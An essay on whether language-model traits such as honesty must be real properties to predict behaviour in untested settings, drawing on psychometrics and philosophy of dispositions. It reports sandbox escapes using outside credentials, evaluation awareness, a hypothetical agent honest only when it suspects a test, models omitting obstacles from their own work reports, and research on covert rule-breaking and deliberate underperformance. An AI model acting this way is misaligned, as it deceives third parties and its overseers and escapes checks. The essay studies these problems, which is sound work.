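# Must a language model's traits be real for us to predict how it will behave in new situations?

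## From a trait score to a forecast

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on vast amounts of text until it can answer questions, hold conversations and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers, researchers and users describe these models with words they usually use for people, such as honest, cautious, agreeable or reckless. These words name traits, which are broad tendencies that people expect to see across many kinds of situation. That breadth makes the words useful, because someone who calls a model honest expects it to tell the truth even in situations nobody has checked.

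Psychologists have long used traits to explain and predict human behavior, but they still disagree about what trait words refer to. The same disagreement now extends to language models, and it matters in practice. Companies use models in settings where nobody has tested them, relying on what tests elsewhere suggested about their character. The dispute is over whether this reliance makes sense only if the trait is a real property of the model, or whether it is enough that the score has predicted well so far.

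Developers make claims of this kind openly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes on its *Alignment* page that it tests "to ensure our models remain honest and harmless under a broad range of circumstances". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". No test covers every circumstance in a broad range, so a claim like Anthropic's always goes beyond the evidence for it.

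### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company is choosing an assistant built on a language model. On a questionnaire, the assistant marks "strongly agree" beside the statement that it never deceives anyone. Reviewers then check a sample of 3,000 of its conversations with users and find no lies. The company concludes that the assistant is honest and makes it a purchasing agent. It now negotiates with suppliers by e-mail, and it could get lower prices by misleading them, for instance by inventing a rival offer. The company expects it to be truthful with suppliers, even though none of the 3,000 conversations included a negotiation.

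The company has two kinds of trait score as evidence. A tester computes a questionnaire score from a model's answers to statements about itself, and a behavioral score from what the model does in test tasks or conversations. In a recent example of behavioral scoring, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of all the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

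Four steps lead from evidence like this to the company's expectation. A tester records the model's responses and computes a score from them. Somebody then attributes a trait to the model based on the score, and somebody uses that trait to predict what the model will do in an unseen situation, meaning one of a kind absent from the evidence for the trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace a similar chain for human personality tests, from behavior through a theory of the trait to test items, scores and predictions. They stress that psychologists calibrate each test on a particular human population, and that the predictions hold for that population.

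### Recording and scoring

Recording an assistant's behavior takes judgment, because reviewers have to decide what counts as a lie before they can report that they found none. If they count only false statements, they will record no lie when an assistant leaves out an inconvenient fact, though omission is a large part of how a buyer might mislead a supplier. They also miss lies they don't know enough to catch.

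The questionnaire has a different weakness, which is that a model's answer may depend more on the form of the question than on its content. A model with a general tendency to agree would mark "strongly agree" beside both "I never deceive anyone" and its opposite. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, call this tendency response bias and give a way to separate it from the trait. They treat each answer as the midpoint of the scale, plus or minus the effect of the trait, plus the bias, plus noise. The trait's effect is added when agreement indicates more of the trait and subtracted when agreement indicates less.

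Two assistants rate the statements "I tell the truth even when it costs me" and "I bend the facts to get my way" on a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3. The first assistant answers 5 and 1. Adding half the difference between its answers, which is 2, to the midpoint gives an estimated trait level of 5. Its average answer is 3, the same as the midpoint, so its estimated bias is zero. The second assistant answers 5 to both statements, so its estimated trait level is 3 and its estimated bias is 2. On a questionnaire made up only of statements like the first statement, both assistants would get the highest score for honesty.

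Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. The inventory covers five broad personality dimensions, which don't include honesty, so the percentages don't give an exact figure for the assistant in the example. The commercial models also tended to show less bias than the openly available ones. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust scores from any questionnaire in which agreement always counts in the same direction.

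Behavioral scores avoid that problem but have another. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, study propensities, which are systematic tendencies in what a model does, as distinct from what it can do. They object that testers often reduce behavior to a single figure that depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose an assistant lies in one of every ten conversations where a lie would be useful, and never otherwise. In a test of 3,000 conversations, the tester should expect three lies (0.1%) if 30 conversations offer such an opening and 150 lies (5%) if 1,500 do, although the assistant is the same. If only ten do, the assistant has about a 35% chance of telling no lies (0.9 to the tenth power), which would give it a spotless record like the one in the example.

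### What attributing a trait adds

To call the assistant honest is to claim that the questionnaire answer and the clean conversations have something in common besides the tester who collected them. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a standard way to state this claim precisely. It represents the trait as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that researchers infer from a pattern in observed responses. The one-factor model has a single latent variable and one equation for each response:

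response = loading × trait + error

The loading measures how strongly the response depends on the trait. The error covers everything else that affects that response. Sühr and colleagues add a constant to the equation for each response's average level, which drops out if one measures each response as a distance from its average.

The table below applies the equation to eight invented models, which cover every combination of trait level (+1 or −1), error in the conversation record (±0.6) and error in the questionnaire (±0.8). The loading is 0.8 for the conversation record and 0.6 for the questionnaire. All the figures are in standard deviations above or below the average model.

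| Model | Trait | Conversation record | Questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B | +1 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| C | +1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| D | +1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| E | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| F | −1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| G | −1 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| H | −1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Across all eight models, the questionnaire score and the conversation record have a correlation of 0.48, which is the product of their loadings. The four models with above-average conversation records (A to D) average 0.6 on the questionnaire, and the other four average −0.6. Models A to D all have the same trait level. The two with the better conversation records, A and B, average 0.6 on the questionnaire, and so do C and D. Once the trait level is known, the conversation record therefore gives no further information about the questionnaire score. This property, that responses are unrelated when the trait is held fixed,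 is called local independence. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, presents it as the basic statistical idea behind latent variables, and the analysis aims to find a latent variable for which it holds.

In practice, researchers see only the two right-hand columns and have to infer the trait. They need more than two responses to do this, because many pairs of loadings would give a correlation of 0.48.

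A factor model can fit the data well whether or not the trait is a common cause, meaning one property that produces several different responses and so explains why they go together. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) point out in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* that responses which influence one another directly can fit the same equations. With language models, the correlation could also come from the developers. Some may be more thorough than others, and may train their models separately to give honest-sounding answers about themselves and to avoid false statements in conversation. The two responses would then go together across models, with no single property inside any model behind both. In that case, the purchasing agent would be truthful with suppliers only if its developer had also trained it for negotiation.

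The word "honesty" may also cover more than one trait. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for those two models. OpenAI reports that they performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developers intend) but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A gap in only one area is easier to explain if candor about one's own work and truthfulness in conversation are separate tendencies than if every honesty test measures the same trait. One comparison by one developer cannot settle this, but such omissions would matter to a supplier.

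The attribution has two more limits. First, as Sühr and colleagues emphasize, loadings estimated on people need not hold for models, so a questionnaire that measures honesty well in people may measure something else in an assistant, or nothing. Second, the equation describes differences between respondents, but the company is deploying one assistant, and Borsboom and colleagues warn that the equation does not explain what produces any single respondent's answers.

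### An index, and two views of the trait

Psychometricians call a model of this kind reflective, because the responses reflect the trait. An index works in the opposite direction and only sums its parts. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, which a researcher calculates from income, education and neighborhood. A raise in salary increases a person's status, not the other way around. Van Bork and colleagues use the example of healthy eating. One person eats many vegetables because they have a large garden, and another eats little sugar because they have strict parents. Both facts count toward healthy eating, although they have nothing to do with each other.

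The company could treat honesty in the same way, by adding a point for the questionnaire to a point for the conversations. This index would describe the evidence fairly, but it would give no reason to expect truthful negotiation, because adding scores together does not connect them to behavior that nobody has measured. The reflective model also weighs the evidence differently. With the loadings above, the best estimate of the trait gives the conversation record about 2.4 times the weight of the questionnaire, because the questionnaire is a noisier measure of the trait. Whoever builds an index chooses its weights.

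Whether the trait in the reflective model is anything more than a term in an equation divides two views.

Trait realism is the view that a trait exists independently of the test and causes the behavior that the test records. A realist who calls the assistant honest believes that one property of the model caused both its questionnaire answers and its clean conversations, and expects the same property to influence what it writes to suppliers.

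Instrumentalism is the view that a trait score is a tool for summary or prediction and need not refer to anything in the model. An instrumentalist keeps an honesty score if assistants that score high on it have misled suppliers less often, and drops it otherwise.

Realists reply that only a real property can support claims about situations that have not occurred, and that test theory makes little sense without one. Van Bork and colleagues favor treating a trait as a cause of test scores when the aim is to measure the trait, but they allow that a score can be useful for prediction without that assumption. Their example is the general factor in intelligence tests, which can predict success at school even if general intelligence does not exist.

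### The unseen situation

For its forecast, the company needs to add an equation to the one-factor model, with truthfulness toward suppliers as the response and a separate loading. If that loading is 0.7, an assistant one standard deviation above average in honesty should be 0.7 standard deviations above average in truthfulness toward suppliers. If the loading is zero, even an accurate honesty score won't help predict that truthfulness. The company can't determine the loading from the questionnaire and the 3,000 conversations. An instrumentalist would estimate it from how other assistants have behaved in purchasing jobs, but no such record exists for a new kind of job. A realist would argue for a value based on what the trait is.

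The realist means a disposition, a property that makes a thing behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar. But a real disposition can be narrow. The assistant may be firmly disposed to tell its user the truth, yet have no such tendency toward third parties whose loss would benefit the user. The company would then have correctly inferred a real property from good evidence, but its forecast would still be wrong.

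Even a correct description of a model's traits can also mislead us about how well it will do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that is slightly too cautious takes the certain $10, a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, and only a model in between makes the best choice, the 50% chance of $30. So a company can't tell whether its purchasing agent will buy better than rival agents just from learning that it is more cautious.

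Every response the tester elicited came from a model that was being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested, and it can undermine the prediction even when every earlier step has gone well. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. Sandbox escapes may therefore have fallen from 39% to 3.1% because the newer model is less inclined to break out, or because it is better at noticing that the sandbox is a test. These explanations lead to opposite forecasts for a real system with weak security, and the sandbox score alone is not enough to choose between them. However, a suspicion that a model voices does not necessarily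 change what it does, and Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and research into the models' inner workings.

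## What a disposition implies about situations that have not occurred

The company's forecast concerns negotiations that have not taken place and, if the company changes its mind, never will. People often make claims of this sort, as when they call a vase fragile although nobody has dropped it. *Introduction* (Crane, 1995), the opening chapter of a debate among three philosophers, borrows an example from D. H. Mellor. Engineers at nuclear power stations take precautions because they know that the fuel could explode. If the precautions always work, the fuel never explodes, but it would be absurd to conclude that the precautions had no point.

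A thing can have a disposition that it never shows. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that the thing has the disposition. Their disagreement affects what the company must establish about the assistant before it can rely on the forecast.

### A license to infer, or a state of the thing

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that a statement about a disposition reports no fact beyond the behavior. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he calls such statements "inference-tickets". Anyone who knows that John Doe knows French may infer from "Doe has read a telegram in French" that Doe has understood it. The statement that he knows French permits many such inferences, for explanation as well as prediction, but it does not describe anything going on inside him. On this view, calling the assistant honest permits us to infer, when a supplier has asked whether there was a rival offer, that the assistant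 gave a true answer.

Ryle argued that a license to infer one fact from another need not rest on a hidden fact that connects them. We often know that a wire conducts electricity without having found anything hidden in it. We would posit the hidden fact only to justify predictions we were already making, and our only evidence for it would be that those predictions are justified. If every inference needed a connecting fact, then the inference to that fact would need another, and so on without end.

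This argument has some force against the company. If its only evidence for an inner state of honesty is the questionnaire and the 3,000 conversations, then assuming that the state exists gives the forecast no more support than that evidence already did.

The philosopher D. M. Armstrong gave the best-known realist answer in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). As *Dispositions, states and causes* (1974) summarizes his theory, a thing has a disposition when it is in a state that causes the relevant behavior, or would cause it if the occasion arose. Armstrong added that one could in principle describe this state without mentioning the disposition. According to Place's *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999), Armstrong took the brittleness of glass to be its molecular structure.

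Armstrong's answer relies on a principle that all three philosophers in Crane's debate accept, that when a statement is true, something in the world makes it true. Suppose nobody ever drops a glass vase or its plastic copy. If dropped, the glass one would have shattered and the plastic one would have bounced. Nothing that happens to the vases accounts for this difference, so it has to lie in what they are now.

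Ryle's view also does a poor job of explaining change. Place recounts an objection by Peter Geach, an early critic, that on this view "the rubber has begun to lose its elasticity" would be about an inference ticket close to its expiry date and not about the rubber. Similarly, if the assistant starts to mislead people after an update, its developer will want to know what changed in the model.

Place defends Ryle on the ground that he was explaining what dispositional words mean and left it to science to explain the dispositions. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, is more critical, but he settles much of the dispute by distinguishing an account of the concept of honesty from an account of what honesty consists in for a particular person or machine. "Honest" may mean no more than "would tell the truth if asked", but a person or machine that fits that description may still have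 an inner state that makes it truthful. Ryle often wrote as if his analysis of the words ruled out such states, and Alston argues that it doesn't.

### The realist argument, step by step

With this much in place, a trait realist can argue as follows.

1. The company's forecast is a claim about what the assistant would do in situations that have not occurred.
2. Such a claim is true only if something that exists now makes it true.
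3. In the assistant's case, that something is an inner state that causes honest behavior.
4. The state that produced the clean conversations would also be at work in negotiations with suppliers.
5. So the company may rely on its forecast only if honesty is a real property of the assistant.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The company is making the forecast to decide whether to hold the negotiations, so it cannot care only about those that will occur, as an instrumentalist might suggest. Thompson (2003), in *Are Dispositions Real?*, observes that a theory which covered only what actually happens would be useless for planning. An engineer could not use it to work out what would have happened if the builders of the Channel Tunnel had chosen one of the losing designs. Similarly, a company comparing three assistants needs to know how the two it rejects would have behaved.

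Ryle would reject premise 2, but the two vases give us a reason to think he is wrong, and there is also a technical one. Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, considers a glass that stops being fragile as soon as someone drops it. To allow for such cases, we have to say that a fragile glass would break if someone dropped it and it stayed fragile. That statement makes sense only if "it is still fragile" is itself true or false at the time, and if it is true, it states a fact. Mellor nevertheless concludes that fragility is not a real property, whereas temperature is. So a realist cannot infer that honesty is a real property of the assistant just from the fact that the assistant is honest.

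The premises are also about what makes a forecast true, while the conclusion is about when the company may rely on it. A person can rely on something without knowing how it works. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Ryle's book, gives the example of a financial genius who knows everything worth knowing about bank balances but has no idea how banks maintain them. So the argument shows at most that a suitable state must exist, not that the company has to identify it.

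That leaves premises 3 and 4, and they are of very unequal weight.

### Why the weights settle so little

The claim that some inner state causes a language model's behavior is almost trivially true. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. They exist now, and anyone who has the file can copy them. Together with the text the model receives and some randomness in choosing words, they cause everything it writes. The weights are a very clear case of an underlying state, and an engineer can describe them without using words like "honest".

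Philosophers who accept that there is such a state disagree about how it relates to the disposition. Armstrong thinks they are the same thing. Place thinks the state is a structure that causes the disposition but is distinct from it, as an engine's moving parts are distinct from its horsepower. Crane takes seriously the possibility that the state is itself a further disposition, with nothing else beneath it. The company can leave this question open, because its forecast is the same on all three views.

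But an assistant that lies to suppliers also has weights, as does one that lies only in French or one that answers at random. If realism about honesty means only that something real in the model causes its honest replies, it is true of every model that has ever given an honest reply, so the company can't use it to predict whether its assistant will be honest with suppliers.

Suppose two assistants have each been truthful in 3,000 conversations. In the first, a single mechanism checks what the assistant is about to write against what it has stored as true, whoever the reader is. In the second, training has produced separate habits for product questions, refunds and complaints, but none for negotiation. Both assistants' honest replies have a real causal basis, but only the first assistant's record gives a reason to expect it to negotiate truthfully. The prediction depends on a common cause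 behind many kinds of honest behavior. The fact that a model has weights does not establish such a cause. Some test theorists infer one from correlations among test responses, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

Calling a language model honest is a bigger claim than calling a vase fragile, because fragility shows itself only in breaking. Mellor's example of a broader disposition is bravery, which people show in very different ways in warfare, bankruptcy, blindness and bereavement. He thinks one can still say roughly what these cases have in common, perhaps that the person willingly does or endures something unpleasant or risky for what they take to be a good end. But cases that fit a common description may not have a common cause, and Mellor allows that people can be brave in some ways and not in others. Even fragility can depend on the kind of stress. A prefabricated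 bridge might break if the builders dropped it on the way to the site and yet withstand ordinary traffic. Honesty may also need to be divided, with separate evidence for honesty toward users and toward suppliers.

Using the trait as an explanation doesn't help either. Geach compared Ryle's statement that the glass broke because it was brittle to the doctor in Molière's play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Place replies that the phrase explains why a particular patient fell asleep after taking opium, since it brings that event under a general tendency, but can't explain the tendency itself. By the same reasoning, "because it is honest" can explain why the assistant gave one customer a true answer. It can't explain why the assistant gives true answers across many kinds of situation, so it doesn't help us predict where the assistant might stop giving them.

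### Which regularity to extend

An instrumentalist may want to predict a model's behavior without appealing to inner states. An assistant that told the truth in 3,000 conversations will probably tell the truth in the next one. Similarly, people correctly expected glass to break long before anyone knew about molecules.

Any record of observations fits more than one regularity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives the classic demonstration. It defines a thing as "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we extend "green" to emeralds that nobody examines before that date, we expect them to be green, but if we extend "grue", the same observations lead us to expect blue ones. Goodman's problem was to say what makes a predicate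 like "green" projectable, meaning that we may carry it over from the cases we have seen to the ones we haven't.

The assistant's record fits several regularities that a sensible person might believe, whereas nobody seriously believes that emeralds are grue. Suppose that none of the 3,000 conversations gave the assistant anything to gain by lying, and that the users were company employees who took turns playing customers.

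| Regularity that fits the record | What it implies about suppliers |
| --- | --- |
| It tells the truth. | It will be truthful. |
| It tells the truth to whoever it is working for. | Nothing, because it is not working for the supplier. |
| It tells the truth when it has nothing to gain by lying. | It may invent a rival offer if that would lower the price. |
| It tells the truth when the situation looks like a test. | It depends on whether the supplier's e-mail looks like a test. |

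Human beings fit each of these descriptions, and an employer who hired a person on such a record would worry about the same things.

Goodman answered that we should prefer predicates with a longer history of successful use in prediction, which he called better entrenched. This favors "green" over "grue", which has no such history. "Honest" also has a long history, but nearly all of it concerns people. Developers have applied the word to language models for only a few years, and the usual reasons for extending it from one human case to another, such as a shared upbringing or a fear of being found out, don't obviously carry over. Entrenchment therefore gives some support to the plain reading of the record, but much less than if the purchasing agent were a person.

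A realist can also answer that we should extend the predicate that matches the cause. Emeralds are green because of their chemical composition, which will not change on Goodman's date. This answer works for emeralds because chemists learned their composition by means other than counting green stones. Ryle's regress also stops where we have such independent evidence. An inner state that we infer only from the record of past behavior adds nothing to that record, but one that we can examine separately does. A physicist, for example, can use the structure of glass to work out how it will behave in heat.

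For language models, separate evidence of this kind would have to come from research into their inner workings, or from experiments that train a trait in one setting and look for it in others. Without it, the realist can predict behavior in new situations no better than the instrumentalist, because each row of the table corresponds to a possible state of the weights and the realist still has to choose a row.

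Ryle describes how people handle such a choice. A man gives up a well-paid post for a humbler government job, and his friends wonder whether he did it out of patriotism or to escape military service. They can ask him, although his answer may not be frank. They can also consider whether his behavior on other occasions fits someone who is timid and hates regimentation or someone who cares little for money and would sacrifice anything to help win the war. The useful occasions are those on which a patriot and a shirker would behave differently, so watching him at his new desk for another thousand days would not help. Similarly, if none of the 3,000 conversations gave the assistant a reason to lie, they don't help the company tell whether it would lie when it had one.

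### Range, masks and removal

Even if the company chooses correctly and one property of the assistant underlies many kinds of honest behavior, the forecast can still fail, because a disposition produces its usual behavior only within a certain range of conditions.

Ryle's John Doe knows French, and we don't take back that claim when he fails to answer because he is asleep, drunk or in a panic, or when he makes mistakes in a highly technical treatise. We expect him to cope with most ordinary tasks, and Ryle thinks the vagueness of "knows French" is not a defect. That is right for most purposes, but an employer who wants Doe to translate patents learns little from the true statement that he knows French. Similarly, we may learn little about how an assistant will negotiate from a true description of its traits, if negotiation is as far outside its ordinary tasks as translating patents is outside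 Doe's.

In a negotiation, honesty also competes with another aim. Ryle holds that the strength of an inclination depends partly on how it fares against others. His example is a man who is very avaricious and rather fond of gardening. When a small financial loss would greatly improve his garden, he is likely to keep the money and go without the orchids. Someone who had seen him only when gardening cost him nothing could easily think him devoted to it.

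Honesty alone doesn't determine what an assistant writes. In discussing beliefs and desires, Place draws a comparison with Ohm's law, in which the current in a wire depends on both the voltage and the resistance, so knowing only one is not enough to predict it. An assistant that never writes anything it represents as false will still mislead a supplier if it mistakes last year's quotation for a current rival offer and cites it.

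Outside conditions can also hide or remove a disposition. Philosophers once hoped to define a disposition with a single conditional: a glass is disposed to break when dropped if and only if it would break if someone dropped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* collects the counterexamples. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material survives being dropped, but it is still fragile. The packing masks the disposition, keeping it from showing without removing it. An antidote does the same to a poison that someone has already swallowed. A fuse, by contrast, makes a live wire go dead at the moment when current would otherwise flow through it, so the event that ought to bring out the disposition removes it.

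The purchasing agent could run into both kinds of interference. Suppose the company instructs it to write only about prices and delivery dates. When a supplier refers to a rival offer that doesn't exist, the agent doesn't correct the mistake, as it would have without the instruction. The instruction masks its honesty, and the company can restore the old behavior by deleting it. If the company instead trains the assistant further on e-mails by its most successful human buyers, some of whom bluffed, the weights change, and the assistant that goes to work is no longer the one the reviewers checked. An instruction to get the lowest price by any means is harder to classify. It leaves the weights unchanged, which suggests that it only masks the honesty. But if the disposition belongs to the assistant as it runs, instructions included, then the honesty is gone. The supplier is misled in either case,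 so the company should check the assistant with the instructions it will have on the job.

A good record can also mislead if something other than the assistant's honesty produced it. The encyclopedia repeats a story about a sturdy gold chalice that isn't fragile but would shatter if dropped, because an angel who dislikes it would make it shatter. Suppose, similarly, that a filter had deleted false statements from the assistant's replies before users or reviewers saw them. The record would contain no false statements whether or not the assistant was honest, and any dishonesty would show when the company connected the assistant to an e-mail system without the filter.

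According to the encyclopedia, adding "under normal conditions" doesn't save the simple conditional, because packing a valuable glass to protect it is perfectly normal. It also warns that "it would break, other things being equal" risks meaning only that the glass would break unless it didn't. Mellor argues that inferring "would break" from "fragile" is safe enough in practice if circumstances in which nothing interferes are common enough, whether or not we can list them. That is reasonable for glasses, since everyone has seen plenty of them fall. But a company that gives an assistant a new job doesn't know how common those circumstances are.

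### Honest when it looks like a test

The last regularity in the table causes the most trouble for anyone who relies on testing. An assistant that tells the truth whenever a situation looks like a test will pass any number of honesty tests, as long as they look like tests.

Developers correct the false statements they catch, and they catch many of them in situations they have set up themselves. Even without any plan to deceive, training might then make a model reliably truthful in situations like those and less so elsewhere. This would be a real disposition, with a causal basis in the weights as solid as that of honesty, so a trait realist cannot dismiss it as unreal.

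Suppose that all 3,000 conversations with the company's employees looked like tests to the assistant. It would then produce a clean record whether it is honest everywhere or only in apparent tests. We therefore can't tell from the 3,000 results which hypothesis is true, and 30,000 more of the same kind wouldn't help.

Now suppose that 10% of the conversations looked real to the model, and that the test-dependent assistant lies in 2% of those. Its chance of lying in any one conversation is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. If the conversations are independent, its chance of getting through all 3,000 without a lie is 0.998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%. A company that initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the test-dependent one a probability of about 0.25%.

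The result depends heavily on the share of conversations that looked real. In the table, we still use the 2% lying rate and even starting odds, and we assume that an honest assistant never lies.

| Share of conversations that looked real | Chance that the test-dependent assistant has a clean record | Probability that the assistant is test-dependent, given a clean record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
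| 0.1% | 94% | 49% |
| 1% | 55% | 35% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The lying rate matters just as much as the share of conversations that looked real, because the chance of a clean record depends only on the product of the two. If 10% of the conversations looked real but the assistant lies in just 0.2% of those, its chance of a clean record is back to 55%. That rate is still harmful, since it means about 20 lies in 10,000 real-looking e-mails to suppliers.

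The company knows neither number for its own assistant. Research on models from 2025 shows that they could tell a test from ordinary use, though imperfectly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, the model rates the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time. The share of tests that looked real to models of that generation was therefore probably not zero. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts in which an AI agent was carrying out a task than on ordinary chats. This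 is a problem for a company that plans to test negotiation by staging it, since a model may recognize a staged purchasing job more easily than a staged chat.

Models can behave better when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. In one of those models, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness lowers the rate of covert actions and that its absence raises it. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the test conditions rather than the models themselves. This fits a weaker version of the test-dependent hypothesis, in which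 recognizing a test improves the models' behavior but isn't required for them to behave well.

Developers can't reliably estimate the share of tests that look real to a model by counting how often its output mentions that it may be under evaluation, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

None of this shows that the purchasing agent would lie to a supplier, but it does show that the company shouldn't start by giving the test-dependent hypothesis odds close to zero, as if it were a philosopher's invention like grue. Adding more conversations like the first 3,000 won't help much. The company needs conversations that look real to the model, which is one reason to draw test situations from actual use. It would learn more from a small record of the assistant's work on the job. If every supplier's e-mail looks real and the test-dependent assistant lies in 2% of its replies, the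 chance that 150 replies contain no lie is about 5%. The company would learn as much from those 150 replies as from 3,000 staged conversations of which one in twenty looked real. To get that evidence, it has to let the assistant write to suppliers, and somebody has to check the replies against the facts.

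## The test-theory argument that latent variables must be real

The company would have more reason to trust its forecast if one property of the assistant caused many kinds of honest behavior. Psychologists often infer such a property from correlations between test scores. In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues went further and argued that the standard methods for analyzing test scores are hard to justify unless the trait exists. If they are right, an instrumentalist who takes an honesty score from a factor model has unknowingly accepted realism.

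### From an equation to an estimate

Borsboom and colleagues begin by distinguishing three stances toward a latent variable. In the formal stance, the trait is a symbol in an equation such as the one-factor model. A mathematician can work out which patterns of scores the equation would produce and how to recover the loadings from those scores. These results only describe what would follow if the equation were true, so we learn nothing from them about any actual assistant.

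From the empirical stance, the trait is a number that a researcher calculates from observed scores, usually as a weighted sum. With the loadings used earlier, 0.8 for the conversation record and 0.6 for the questionnaire, the best estimate of an assistant's honesty is 0.67 times its conversation record plus 0.28 times its questionnaire score. An assistant one standard deviation above average on both gets 0.95. A researcher can calculate this estimate whether or not it corresponds to anything in the assistant.

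If the researcher calls 0.95 an estimate, it has to be an estimate of something other than a symbol in an equation, because an assistant can't have an amount of a symbol. An ontological stance is a position on what that something is. A realist thinks it is the trait itself. A constructivist thinks researchers have made the trait up, perhaps for good reasons. An operationalist thinks there is nothing beyond the sum. Borsboom and colleagues argue that only the realist can consistently use the equation to interpret the sum.

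### A new trait for every test

Operationalism is the easiest rival to attack. Borsboom and colleagues suggest taking a textbook on latent variables and replacing "latent variable" with "weighted sum of scores" throughout. The book becomes nonsense, because a sum can't underlie the responses it was calculated from.

Their more serious argument needs only three test items. Suppose the items check whether an assistant is truthful about products, refunds and complaints. An operationalist defines a trait by the procedure that measures it, so the product and refund items measure one trait, and the refund and complaint items measure another. The three items together therefore can't measure a single trait, and an operationalist can't even state the hypothesis that they do. Adaptive tests, which give different people different items and place everyone on one scale, would make no sense either. If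 we added an item about negotiating with suppliers, the test would measure yet another trait, so nobody could apply a score from the customer items to dealings with suppliers.

The argument defeats a view that few instrumentalists need to hold. An empiricist can also say that a trait term gets its meaning from its connections to other terms in a network of claims. Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* describes this option alongside operationalism. "Honesty" would then mean more than any one test, but it would not have to refer to a cause. Or an instrumentalist can treat the three items as a sample from a larger set of situations, as domain theory does, and say that both pairs of items estimate performance on that set.

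### Something to be wrong about

Suppose assistant A has an estimated honesty of 0.5 and assistant B an estimated honesty of 0. With the loadings above, and if traits and errors follow normal distributions, there is still about a 26% chance that B is more honest. Test theory consists largely of calculations like this one. Borsboom and colleagues argue that such a calculation makes sense only if there is a fact about which assistant is more honest, because otherwise the ranking could not be mistaken. The same argument applies to estimating a loading.

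They don't think Bayesian statistics avoids this conclusion, because a Bayesian spreads a total probability of 100% over the possible values of a quantity and so is certain that one of those values is correct.

They also ask what a constructivist can mean by assuming that a model is true, as every test of fit requires. If the constructivist means only that the model fits the observations, then assuming one model is the same as assuming any other that fits them equally well. For example, a model with a single honesty trait might fit as well as a model with two correlated traits, honesty toward users and honesty toward third parties. A researcher could then estimate the correlation between the two traits while assuming that there is only one.

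These arguments show that a measurement can be in error only if there is something for it to be wrong about, but that something does not have to be a trait. An assistant that has told no lies in 3,000 conversations may still lie in one of the next million. If it does, a tester who reports a lying rate of zero is wrong about the rate over those million conversations. That rate has a true value even if each lie has a different cause.

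A Bayesian does not have to be certain that honesty exists, either. They could assign a probability of 40% to the hypothesis that no single trait underlies the scores, and spread the remaining 60% over possible trait levels. The 26% chance of having ranked A and B wrongly would then be conditional on the one-factor model being true.

Borsboom and colleagues partly concede this, saying they have shown that realism is the natural interpretation of these procedures, "not that it is the only interpretation". They leave constructivists to work out another.

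### Why predictions succeed

They make two objections to instrumentalism in particular. The first, which comes from earlier philosophers of science, is that an instrumentalist has no explanation for why the model predicts anything. The second is that an instrumentalist, who regards the trait as merely a convenient tool, has no reason to adopt the one-factor model's weights. Those weights, 2.4 to 1 in favor of the conversation record, follow from treating both scores as effects of one trait.

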